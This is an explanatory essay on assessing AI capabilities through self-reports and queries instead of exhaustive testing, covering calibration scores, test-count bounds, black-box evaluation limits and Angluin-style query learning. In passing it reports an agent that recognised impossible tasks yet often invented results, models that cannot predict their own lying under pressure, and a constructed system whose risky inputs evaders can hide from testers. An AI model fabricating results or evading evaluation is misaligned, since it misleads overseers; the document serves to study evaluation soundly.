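# Asking AI systems what they can do as an alternative to exhaustive testing

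## Testing a system and asking it what it can do

An evaluator may try to learn what an AI system can do by running it in many situations or by asking it more general questions. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a customer who wants a robot to bring her groceries but isn't sure it can. She could ask a human courier whether he would pick up orders for several people on one trip, or whether he thinks refrigerated food can travel in an ordinary bag. If he answered yes to the second question in summer, she would be worried, and she would have learned something about many deliveries before any food got warm.

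She would like to learn as much about the robot. Reading its software is rarely an option, because she did not design it, the code may be unavailable or hard to understand, and the robot's behaviour may change as it learns. She can instead send it across town with a carton of yoghurt on a July afternoon and check the yoghurt at the door. This is a *behavioural test*, which means running a system in one particular situation and recording whether it succeeds. *Exhaustive testing* means running such a test in every situation in the range that matters. Ten kinds of food, ten distances, ten outdoor temperatures and two kinds of bag would require 2,000 trips, even before accounting for traffic. If she stops early, most of the combinations remain untried, and she can learn only a limited amount about them from any sample of trips.

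### Capabilities, preconditions and effects

The customer wants a *capability*, which is the ability to bring about a given result in a stated range of situations. "The yoghurt arrived cold on Tuesday" is the outcome of one test, while "It delivers chilled food cold on any trip under twenty minutes" describes a capability. The twenty-minute limit is a *success condition*, something that must be true of a situation for the system to succeed in it.

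Some conditions for success have nothing to do with a system's skill. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a task permits from what an agent can solve. In one of their examples, a command-line agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed, which no agent could do. A delivery robot sent for milk has the same problem if the shop has sold out, and an evaluator who counts that trip against the robot's driving or packing will describe the robot incorrectly.

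Researchers in automated planning write conditions of this sort in a notation that goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the system can carry it out, and *effects*, which are what the action changes. Verma and colleagues give the example of loading a package into a truck. The preconditions are that the truck and the package are at the same place, and the effects are that the package is in the truck and no longer at that place.

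A *query* is any question that an evaluator puts to a system, from "what happens here?" to "where would you succeed?". Suppose the evaluator asks what would happen if the delivery agent loaded the same package into the same truck twice. The answer gives the number of steps the agent completed and the state in which it ended. Here, the agent completed one step and ended with the package inside the truck, which had not moved. The second load failed because the package was no longer on the ground to be picked up. This single answer is evidence that one effect of loading is to remove one of its own preconditions.

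A *capability model* collects such facts by listing each capability's preconditions and effects in words the user already understands. The user can read each entry as a conditional statement: if the preconditions hold, the system can bring about the effects. The level of detail matters. *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2023) uses "actions" for primitive steps, such as keystrokes in a video game, and "capabilities" for high-level behaviour, such as navigating to a room. In a user study it summarises, people answered questions about a system's behaviour faster and more accurately when the description covered capabilities rather than primitive actions.

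### Carrying out the task and giving an account of it

In the 2021 experiments, the agent answers the truck question, "what would happen if you executed this plan?", by executing the plan in a simulator. An assessment module connects the agent to the simulator, gives it the plan, and takes the simulated outcome as the response. The agent does not reflect on itself, although the question's wording suggests that it does. In an *answer by execution* like this one, the evaluator lets the system act, usually in a simulator, and reports what happened. This is still testing, but it takes less work than exhaustive testing because an interrogation algorithm chooses the plans well.

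Verma and colleagues also allow for agents that have their own lookahead model, a component that predicts the results of their actions. If that model is reliable, the evaluator may not need an external simulator and can ask the agent "what do you think would happen if you did" a given plan. The resulting description would then reflect the agent's self-assessment. This type of answer, which a system gives about itself without carrying out the task, is a *self-report*.

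The 2021 paper covers the difference in only a few sentences, but how far to trust an answer depends almost entirely on it. An answer by execution can be wrong because the simulator is wrong, as the paper acknowledges. If the simulator leaves out temperature, the simulated milk always arrives in good condition. A self-report can also be wrong because the system's account of itself doesn't match its behaviour. If the robot's lookahead model were based only on winter deliveries, its answers about ordinary bags would be clear and consistent but false for half the year, and asking again would produce the same answers.

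Mathematical guarantees do not remove this problem. Verma and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates with descriptions functionally equivalent to the agent's model, provided that the notation can express that model. The description matches what the agent does in the simulator when the answers come from execution, but when they come from self-reports, the algorithm can at best describe the lookahead model accurately, including its winter bias.

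Language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots and many software agents, will answer almost any question about themselves, which makes it easy to compare what they say with what they do. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) judges such answers by whether they agree with the model's observed behaviour. One test asks a model whether an edit to its prompt would change its answer. In one example, two models say it would not, although the edit changes the answer from 623 to 622. Running a model once on each version of the prompt settles the question. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' direct predictions of their own behaviour with measured rates across nine evaluations and found a correlation of only +0.04. Their evaluations cover behaviour such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure, so the figure applies only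 loosely to questions about ability, but it is still a reason not to take self-reports at face value.

A system may describe its limits correctly and still not act accordingly. Chen and colleagues gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of them, but it also declined the task for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. Because the second score combines several requirements, the gap of 28 tasks does not measure exactly how often the agent recognized an obstacle but failed to act on it. The gap does show why evaluators should record what a system says separately from what it does.

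A model asked to forecast whether it will succeed at a task may solve the task before answering. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) encountered this problem in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* when they asked models for their probability of succeeding at short Python programming tasks. Reasoning models write out hidden intermediate steps before they reply, and on a short task those steps can contain the entire solution. A probability given after a finished attempt is no longer a forecast in the intended sense, so the researchers set the reasoning budget to zero for these tasks. The result is a *self-forecast*, a self-report in the form of a probability that the system will succeed.

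Despite these weaknesses, self-reports are worth collecting, mainly because execution is often unavailable. There may be no adequate simulator, the task may take days, or a failed attempt may do damage. A single self-report can also cover a range of situations, while each execution covers only one plan from one starting point.

### Where the idea comes from

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how a learner can identify an unknown set by asking an "oracle" particular types of question. In its poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. The learner can ask whether a specific pair belongs to the set, much as an evaluator runs one behavioural test. It can also propose a general rule and receive either confirmation or a counterexample. The number of questions the learner needs depends partly on which types it can ask.

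This theory assumes that the oracle answers correctly. Angluin saw that a human expert might not, because someone who can classify a given pair of hands may be unable to judge whether a whole proposed rule is right. She replaced that judgment with a check against random examples. An AI system asked what it can do is in the expert's position, with the added complication that the question is about the system itself.

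Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, gives the practical motive. He is concerned with systems that carry out tasks their users assign, such as household robots, factory robots and digital assistants that plan holidays. He proposes that such systems should make it easy for operators to *learn* how to use them safely. This is stronger than requiring that operators find them easy to use safely, which he says ignores the training someone needs to qualify as an operator and so lets the maker of an unsafe product blame every accident on insufficient training. The stronger principle makes the system responsible for training its operators, and it requires measuring how hard and how costly the learning is. A factory robot that takes new instructions from people with no background in AI needs this principle, but a robot vacuum cleaner can do without it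 because it requires so little of its owner.

To find a manufacturing robot's limits, Srivastava suggests asking it "under which situations would you be able to create the proposed assembly?" rather than testing its response to every possible situation. He adds that how easy a system is to assess depends on the class of queries it can answer. His short position paper reports no experiments. In support, it cites the simulator interface of Verma and colleagues, which answers the narrower question of what happens when the agent executes a given plan from a given state. To answer a question about *all* the situations in which an assembly is possible, the system must either search through a great many executions or rely on a self-report.

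Research on confidence in language models developed separately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, traces it to 2022 work by Kadavath, Lin and others, who had models evaluate their answers or assign probabilities to them. Barkan and colleagues point out that most of the later literature concerns a model's confidence after it has answered. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs the estimate beforehand, but researchers have studied such advance estimates much less.

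### How to score a forecast

An evaluator can compare a system's self-forecasts with its actual results on the tasks. For example, the delivery robot might state its chance of success before each of five trips.

| Trip | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | failure | 0.81 |
| C | 0.8 | success | 0.04 |
| D | 0.8 | failure | 0.64 |
| E | 0.6 | failure | 0.36 |

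*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of success. If the robot were well calibrated, about 80% of the trips it gave a 0.8 probability of success would succeed over the long run. *Overconfidence* is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. The robot's average forecast was 0.8 and it succeeded on two of five trips, so its overconfidence is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

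Forecasts that are too high on some tasks can offset forecasts that are too low on others, so a system can have zero overconfidence and still be poorly calibrated. The *expected calibration error* guards against this. The evaluator groups forecasts of similar size, takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. For the five trips, the result is also 0.4, because every difference has the same sign.

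The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{0.01+0.81+0.04+0.64+0.36}{5} = 0.372.$$

Lower scores are better, and these forecasts do worse than the 0.25 a robot would score by answering 0.5 every time. Because the errors are squared, a robot whose true chance of success is $p$ gets an expected score of $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$ for stating $c$, which is lowest when $c = p$. With a true chance of 0.4, stating 0.8 scores 0.40 on average and stating 0.4 scores 0.24. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. Hathidara uses it as a training reward because overstating or understating the chance of success worsens the expected score.

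*Discrimination* depends on the order of the forecasts, not their size. Its usual measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a task the system solves got a higher forecast than one it fails, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two successes and three failures make six pairs. The success has the higher forecast in three pairs (A over D, A over E, C over E), two pairs are tied, and in one the failed trip B has a higher forecast than the successful trip C. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

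A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Subtracting 0.4 from every forecast in the table removes the overconfidence and lowers the Brier score to 0.212, but the AUROC stays at 0.67 because the order is the same. A robot that forecast 0.4 before every trip would also have no overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its forecasts wouldn't help a customer choose which orders to give it. The forecasts in the table would give her some help, and she could have corrected their bias after watching enough trips, but no uniform correction like that can fix a bad ordering.

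Confidence scores can rank successful attempts above failed ones for uninteresting reasons. Hathidara points out that when an agent states its confidence at every step of a long task, the scores from later steps may rank well merely because the task is nearly over. He adds that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can raise the AUROC even if the agent cannot tell which attempts at a given task are likely to succeed. He therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and at the same step.

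## What a finite number of tests can establish

The 2,000 trips in the grocery example came from only four features of a delivery. Suppose twenty yes-or-no conditions can affect the result, such as whether it is raining, whether the lift works and whether the customer has a dog. If they vary independently, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations, and each further condition doubles the number. A simulator that ran one test per second would test them all in twelve days, but with thirty conditions it would need 34 years. With twenty conditions, real deliveries lasting an hour each would take about 120 years if run one after another.

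Ordinary language can express infinitely many tasks, because a request can always be made longer. Even if every request had to be exactly twenty words long and use a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible strings. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but nobody has a list of the meaningful ones.

### What a clean run of tests is worth

An evaluator who cannot test everything can draw situations at random from those in which people will use the system. If the system fails in a share $p$ of them, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

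$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A system that fails at least 5% of the time has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing 59 tests in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Fifty-nine clean tests therefore support the claim that a system fails less than 5% of the time, while 58 fall just short. By the same standard, claiming a failure rate below 1% takes 299 clean tests, and claiming one below one in a million takes about three million. If the evaluator accepts one failure, the 5% claim takes 93 tests instead of 59.

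The formula doesn't include the total number of situations, so fifty-nine random tests support the same claim whether there are 2,000 situations or a million. This is why sampling works. However, the evaluator only gets a failure rate. The customer learns that fewer than one delivery in twenty goes wrong, but not whether the failures are scattered through the year or are all the ice cream orders in July. She could learn that from a success condition, but she can't work one out from a test run with no failures.

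### Three hundred million miles

Self-driving cars show how quickly the number of tests needed can become impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, treats every mile as a test that a car can pass or fail. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

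That is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate matched that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

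Frequent failures are much easier to study. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough for the first kind of claim, and the fleet could drive that far in a month. Rarer failures take more miles to study, so testing gets harder as the cars improve. The formula also doesn't account for software updates during a long trial. If the developer updates the software halfway through, the earlier miles are evidence about the old version.

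The number of miles needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different criterion for fatal crashes, which he calls "Vision Zero". He found that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need only millions of miles, while Sweden would require 1.9 billion because fatal crashes are already so rare there. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers will have to supplement road tests with other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios, and that some uncertainty will still remain.

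### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound applies to the mix of situations the evaluator sampled. If the robot makes 59 deliveries without a failure in January, the customer can be fairly confident about January, but the ordinary bag might fail every time in July.

She can still put a limit on July's failure rate if she knows how much the two mixtures differ. If no kind of trip is more than ten times as common in her use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate under test. To support a failure rate below 5% in use, she then needs a rate below 0.5% under test, which takes 598 clean trips instead of 59. If her use includes a kind of trip that never occurred in the tests, no such multiple exists, and the clean run puts no limit on how often that kind goes wrong.

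Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into a limit on every possible way of analysing the results. (He is not the Srivastava who suggested asking the manufacturing robot about its limits.) "Black-box" means that the evaluator sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. One of his examples is a car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Let the risky situations make up a share $t$ of the tests and a share $u$ of use, and let $L$ be the difference in average loss between risky and ordinary situations, with losses running from 0 to 1. He compares a safe system with one that differs from it only in the risky situations. With probability $(1-t)^n$ a random sample of $n$ tests contains no risky situation, and the two systems then produce identical results. For at least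 one of the two, any estimate of the average loss in use will therefore have an expected error of at least

$$\frac{uL}{4}(1-t)^n.$$

If the car always fails in snow and never elsewhere, and it snows in one test in a thousand but on every trip once the car is in use, 100 tests leave an expected error of at least 0.23. The evaluator would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one snowy trip.

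Srivastava constructs systems in which choosing each test in the light of earlier results does not help the evaluator, because the risky inputs are scattered so evenly that every new input has the same small chance of being risky. The guaranteed error is much smaller for these systems, at most $tL/4$, since their risky inputs are on average no more common in use than in testing. He then uses cryptography to construct systems whose risky inputs are common in use but cannot be found in testing in any practical amount of time. Whoever deploys such a system holds a secret key that generates risky inputs at will, and the evaluator does not have the key.

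These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The most important assumption is that the unsafe system gives no sign of trouble outside the risky situations. Many real faults do give signs. For example, a robot whose bags fail in July will probably deliver some lukewarm yoghurt in May. His proposed remedy, looking inside the model with a probe that detects the risky state, is less convincing. It requires a sample of inputs from actual use. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the state is risky and when it is not, his formula requires about 62,000 inputs to estimate the average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the evaluator can score the system's answers on such a sample, averaging the scores requires 738 inputs for the same precision. The paper is a preprint, and the printed proof of his formula still contains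 abandoned calculations.

### Several environments at once

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a sample of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They define a task as a distribution over test items together with a judge that turns each output into a result, such as pass or fail. A capability is any summary of the system that depends only on how its results are distributed on each task in the family, such as a list of average losses, one per task, or the loss on the worst task. For addition, each pair of numbers can be its own task, so the family is infinite.

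This definition separates the range of cases from the way of summarizing them, which a statement like "it can add" does not distinguish. Both affect how many tests an evaluator needs.

Wu and colleagues first consider a system that people will use in $m$ different environments, which could be neighbourhoods, hospitals or groups of users. The evaluator wants to estimate the average loss in each environment, with all the estimates accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the worst case this takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests. The proof uses environments with nothing in common, so a test in one gives no information about the others. Estimating only the loss in the worst environment is no easier, because any of them might be the worst.

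Overlap between the environments can reduce the cost a great deal. Instead of sampling each one separately, the evaluator draws all the tests from a single pool and reweights the results. If a type of delivery is twice as common in one neighbourhood as in the pool, its result counts double in that neighbourhood's average. Large weights make an average unreliable, so the pool should not be too far from any of the environments. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ²-radius (chi-squared radius),

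$$V = \min_q \max_i \sum_z \frac{(p_i(z)-q(z))^2}{q(z)},$$

where $p_i(z)$ is the probability of item $z$ in environment $i$ and $q(z)$ is its probability in the pool. They prove that a number of tests on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough.

Suppose there are 1,000 neighbourhoods, and each orders half of the possible types of delivery, with each of those types equally common. If the pool contains every type equally often, each weight is either 0 or 2 and $V$ is at most 1. Testing the neighbourhoods separately takes about $1000\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tests, so pooling reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 500, ignoring constants. If the neighbourhoods had no types of delivery in common, $1+V$ would equal 1,000 and pooling would not reduce the number of tests.

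The dependence on $V$ is close to the best possible, although the proof covers only test procedures whose sampling does not badly neglect any environment. The logarithm of $m$ is also unavoidable in general. The upper bound holds regardless of how the system works inside, so it is useful for systems that nobody understands, but it requires the evaluator to know how common each item is in each environment. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the task family and leave the case of partial knowledge to future work. Like the grocery customer, most people who deploy an AI system have only partial knowledge.

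### Claims that allow no exceptions

An average is the wrong summary for a claim about every case, such as the claim that a program can add or that a robot never blocks a fire exit. Wu and colleagues show that tests alone can fail to establish such claims, even when the system is known to be simple.

They consider Boolean circuits, which are networks of elementary logic gates that take a string of $b$ bits and return a single bit. An output of 1 means that the system fails in that situation, and the evaluator wants to know how many of the $2^b$ situations are failures, give or take $M$. The theorem is that if

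$$n\,(2M+1) \le 2^{\,b-2},$$

no procedure with $n$ tests can give such an answer with probability 2/3 for every circuit, even if it chooses each test after seeing the earlier results.

The proof chooses a circuit by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, it fails on $2M+1$ consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. Under the condition above, the tests have at most a 1/4 chance of including any of these failing inputs. If they include none, the evaluator sees only passes whichever way the coin landed, and no single number is within $M$ of both 0 and $2M+1$. The evaluator is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than 1/3. The circuit needs only enough gates to check whether its input lies between two fixed numbers, so it stays small however many inputs there are.

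With the twenty conditions from the start of this section, the right-hand side is 262,144. After 1,000 clean tests, an evaluator cannot reliably tell a robot that never fails from one that fails in 261 of the 1,048,576 situations. This is consistent with the 3/n bound, which after 1,000 clean tests allows a failure rate of 0.3%, or about 3,100 situations. Whether 261 bad situations are tolerable depends on the job. They probably are for chilled yoghurt, but even one disproves a claim that the robot never fails.

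The theorem concerns the hardest circuit of a given size, and Wu and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds for neural networks. Still, limiting the system's size was not enough to let the evaluator infer how it would behave in situations she hadn't tested from how it behaved in those she had.

### Choosing a small set of tests

Before turning to general questions, an evaluator should consider running fewer tests and choosing them well. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) studied this for AI agents in *Evaluating More with Less*. They compared fourteen ways of choosing a subset of a benchmark's tasks without running the agent first. They used ten public benchmarks of 45 to 607 tasks, each with published results for between 12 and 101 agents, so they could check each subset against the agent's full results.

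Category partition did best at estimating an agent's overall success rate. It sorts tasks by features such as the software project they come from, the length of the description and whether it contains an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. For an agent based on OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 problems chosen this way cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points from the full success rate. Across thirteen agents on that benchmark, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for 100 tasks chosen at random.

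Category partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks when it ran a fifth of the tasks. But on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. Random choice, which has no systematic bias, remained hard to beat.

Finding failures requires choosing tasks differently. Asgari and colleagues had a separate language model rate the difficulty of each task and ran the hardest ones first. The GPT 5.2 Codex agent fails 136 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 100 tasks, the best version of this method found a median of 53 of those failures, leaving 83 undiscovered, while random selection found 27.4. But using the success rate on those hard tasks to estimate the agent's overall rate would give an error of 25.8 percentage points. The hard tasks also cost more to run, at $80 for the hundred.

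Anyone who retests an agent after every change has good reason to start with a subset that cuts testing by 80%. But a subset can at best reproduce the full benchmark's result. If the benchmark has faulty scoring or is nothing like the work a customer has in mind, even a well-chosen subset has the same defects.

The difficulty ratings helped because they added information that the test results didn't contain. The model rated the tasks without any data on the agent's performance, yet using its ratings nearly doubled the number of failures found. An agent's forecasts of its own performance could help in a similar way.

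### What a general question has to add

In the theorems of Wu and colleagues and in Srivastava's black-box results, the evaluator can ask only what happens in a particular situation. Asking a broader question, such as "where would you succeed?", does not by itself avoid the limits. If the robot, or an algorithm working on its behalf, answers by running deliveries in a simulator, the answer depends on those runs and on what the evaluator already knew. The broader question can reduce the number of tests needed only when known structure lets one run settle many situations.

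Wu and colleagues give an artificial example of such structure. Suppose the evaluator knows that the robot fails exactly when an odd number of conditions from some unknown group hold. If the group is empty, the robot never fails. Otherwise, it fails in exactly half of all situations, so it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten random tests in a row. With twenty tests, each switching on a single condition, she could identify the whole group and predict the result in all 1,048,576 situations. More ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that a longer trip is never easier, helps in the same way when she wants to learn a success condition.

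Without structure of this kind, the answer has to contain information that the tests do not provide. A self-report can, because the system may have information about itself from its design or training. For example, 1,000 tests will probably miss the circuit's 261 consecutive failures among a million inputs. If the evaluator asks for one input on which the circuit fails and gets a true answer, she can confirm it with a single test. Because the failures are consecutive, about forty more tests will then find where they start and end. If the answer is that there is no such input, she has no particular input to test, and checking the answer by sampling would take as many tests as if she had never asked.

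## Kinds of question and what each one costs

An evaluator can ask a system to name one failure, but she can also ask other kinds of question. The table lists six questions for the delivery robot, roughly in order of how much she learns from one answer.

| Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Would you succeed in this situation? | yes or no |
| How far would you get with this plan, and where would you end up? | a number of steps and a final state |
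| Which precondition failed? | one or more conditions |
| Can you name a situation you could handle? | a situation, or "there is none" |
| Is this description of your success condition right? | yes, or a counterexample |
| Which situations could you handle? | the whole success condition |

With twenty yes-or-no conditions, a "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit of information and a named situation carries up to twenty. The answer to the open question at the bottom can take 1,048,576 bits, because the robot might succeed in any subset of the 1,048,576 situations and describing an arbitrary subset takes one bit per situation. The answer is short only if success follows a rule the evaluator can put into words, such as "any trip under twenty minutes". The order is also only approximate in places. For example, a "yes" to a proposed description tells the evaluator exactly when the robot succeeds,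 while a "no" gives her a single situation.

An evaluator can sometimes combine simple answers into a more detailed one. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) does this with game-playing agents that report only whether they can get from one state to another. To find out what happens if an agent goes to a door and tries to open it without the key, the program first queries whether the agent can get from its starting point to the door, and then whether it can get from there to a state in which the door is open. A "yes" followed by a "no" means that the agent completes the first step and ends up at the door. A ten-step plan takes up to ten such questions.

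### Angluin's six queries

Several of these questions correspond to queries in Angluin's theory, if the unknown set is the set of situations where the robot succeeds. "Would you succeed here?" is a *membership query*. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a description of the set and receives either "yes" or a counterexample. "Name a situation you could handle" is close to a *disjointness query*, in which the learner proposes a set and the oracle either confirms that it doesn't overlap with the unknown set or gives an element of both. Angluin found a question of this kind in Shapiro's early-1980s debugging system for the programming language Prolog. When a sorting program doesn't work correctly, the system asks the programmer whether there is any correct output for the list [2,1], and the programmer supplies [1,2].

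For her other three types, the oracle also gives a counterexample when it answers "no". A *subset query* amounts to "do you succeed in all of these situations?", a *superset query* to "do you succeed only in these?", and an *exhaustiveness query* to "do you succeed in every situation outside these?". In all six types, the learner proposes something and the oracle checks it. The open question "which situations could you handle?" is not on the list, since answering it would leave the learner nothing to learn.

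Membership queries require the evaluator to specify the situation completely, which makes them more demanding than they look. Angluin gives the example of an expert who reads X-rays for tumours. To query the expert about a particular combination of features, a program must first produce a simulated X-ray that shows them. She suggests that questions in a higher-level vocabulary may be more reasonable in this case.

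### Twenty conditions

Suppose the robot succeeds exactly when some of the twenty conditions have the required values. For example, it might need dry weather, a working lift and no dog, while the other seventeen conditions don't matter. Logicians call a list of requirements that must all hold a *conjunction*. Each condition can be required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant, so there are 3²⁰ possible conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. If every yes-or-no answer halved the number of remaining candidates, 32 questions would be enough.

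Asking about single situations can take far more questions. In the worst case, all twenty conditions matter and only one combination works. Angluin imagines an opponent who has not yet decided which combination it is. Whenever the evaluator asks about one, the opponent says "no" and crosses it off. The answers are consistent with every combination still on the list, so the evaluator can't be certain until only one is left, after 1,048,575 questions. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) compares the problem to a combination lock, which stays shut after a wrong combination and gives no hint about which digits were wrong.

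Suppose the robot truthfully names one situation it can handle. The evaluator asks whether it would still succeed if only the first condition changed. If it would fail, that condition has to keep its value, and otherwise the condition is irrelevant. She changes the first condition back, does the same with the second, and continues through the list. After twenty questions she knows the whole success condition.

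How much the named situation saves depends on how rare success is. If only five conditions matter, one situation in 32 is a success, so she will find one after 32 random tries on average. If all twenty matter, trying the combinations in random order takes about half a million tries on average. She doesn't always need the robot's opinion, because any successful delivery in its records will also do as a starting point. Walsh and colleagues get their successful example from a teacher who demonstrates a better course of action when the learner does badly, and a single demonstration reveals the lock's combination. If some of the lock's digits don't matter, the learner needs at most one demonstration for each of those. Walsh and Littman prove a similar result for actions in the STRIPS notation in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*. A learner can acquire these actions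 efficiently from raw experience only if their preconditions are limited in size, but it doesn't need that limit if a teacher supplies worked solutions on demand.

A learner can learn even more from a well-chosen example. *Monotone* conditions, such as a working lift, can help but never hurt. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) describes a teacher who, for conditions like these, shows one success in which only the relevant conditions hold, then one failure for each of them, with only that condition switched off. A learner who knows that the teacher chooses examples this way needs only the success, because the failures can be inferred from it. An evaluator could likewise ask the robot for the *barest* situation it can handle and infer the success condition from that one answer. But she would be relying on the robot to be right that nothing more could be taken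 away, which is most of what she wanted to find out.

The twenty questions make good use of failures. Before the evaluator has found a first success, she learns very little from a failure, because any of the conditions could be responsible. When a question changes only one condition of a known success, a failure shows exactly which condition is required. Successes alone are not enough. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a delivery robot whose records contain only blue crates. A learner that only observes may conclude that crates have to be blue, though one question about a red crate would settle the matter.

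The same problem appears in *STRIPS-WM* (2026), a method that learns preconditions and effects from images. Its training includes negative evidence, which pushes the learned preconditions to rule out actions never observed in a given state. Trained without this evidence, the method still fitted every transition it had seen, but it also allowed many actions in states where they had never been observed, and its plans had a 0% success rate in both test domains.

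### Without a plain conjunction

Twenty questions are enough because the evaluator already knew that success required every condition to hold, so she can examine each one separately. If she were wrong about how the conditions combine, she could receive twenty true answers and still draw a false conclusion.

Suppose the robot needs either a lift or a ramp to reach the customer's door, and the situation it named has both. It would still succeed if only one of them were missing. The evaluator therefore records both as irrelevant and sends the robot to a building that has neither, where it fails.

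She can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the robot needs the address and its map to be in the same language, and in the named situation both are in English. Changing only one of them makes the robot fail, so she concludes that both must be in English. She then turns away customers whose address and map would both have been in Spanish, though the robot could have served them. This mistake loses her some business, whereas the mistake about the lift leaves a customer's shopping at the bottom of the stairs.

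Both examples fit a more general form called *k-CNF*. This is a list of requirements that must all hold, where each can be met by any of up to $k$ alternatives, as in "a lift or a ramp". A plain conjunction is the case $k = 1$, and the two examples need $k = 2$. Angluin shows that equivalence queries alone are enough to learn such a condition.

For a plain conjunction, the evaluator first proposes that every condition must be both true and false. No situation satisfies that, so this amounts to proposing that the robot never succeeds. If she is wrong, the counterexample is a situation in which the robot succeeds, the same information she would have got by asking it to name one. She strikes out the twenty requirements that this situation violates and proposes the other twenty. Each further counterexample is another success and removes at least one more requirement. She needs at most 22 proposals,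 including the one that receives a "yes".

With more alternatives she starts from a longer list, and the number of queries can reach

$$(2n+1)^k.$$

For twenty conditions this general bound is 41 when $k=1$, 1,681 when $k=2$ and 68,921 when $k=3$. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) reports similar growth for learning preconditions from records of past actions. Allowing $k$ alternatives raises the first term of its bound on the number of examples to the $k$th power. It is therefore still practical for an evaluator who suspects simple either-or requirements to look for them, but this formula gives no useful limit without some assumption about the number of alternatives.

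### Why counterexamples matter

A robot may also have several different ways of succeeding. It might reach the door by the lift if the power is on, or by the stairs if the load is light and the stairwell is clear. If there are $m$ such sets of conditions, each sufficient by itself, and all the conditions are monotone, computer scientists call the form *monotone DNF*. Angluin gives an efficient method for learning it that combines two types of query.

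The evaluator again begins by proposing that the robot never succeeds, and receives a success as the counterexample. She then switches off the conditions one at a time, asking each time whether the robot would still succeed, and switches a condition back on only if it would not. (In the example with the lift and the ramp, she would switch off the lift, leave it off, and then discover that the robot now needs the ramp.) The conditions still on at the end form one set that is just sufficient for success. She adds this set to her description and proposes the new version, and the next counterexample leads her to another way of succeeding. With $n$ conditions and $m$ ways of succeeding, the method takes at most $m+1$ equivalence queries and $mn$ membership queries. For twenty conditions and eleven ways of succeeding, the limit is 12 + 220 = 232 questions.

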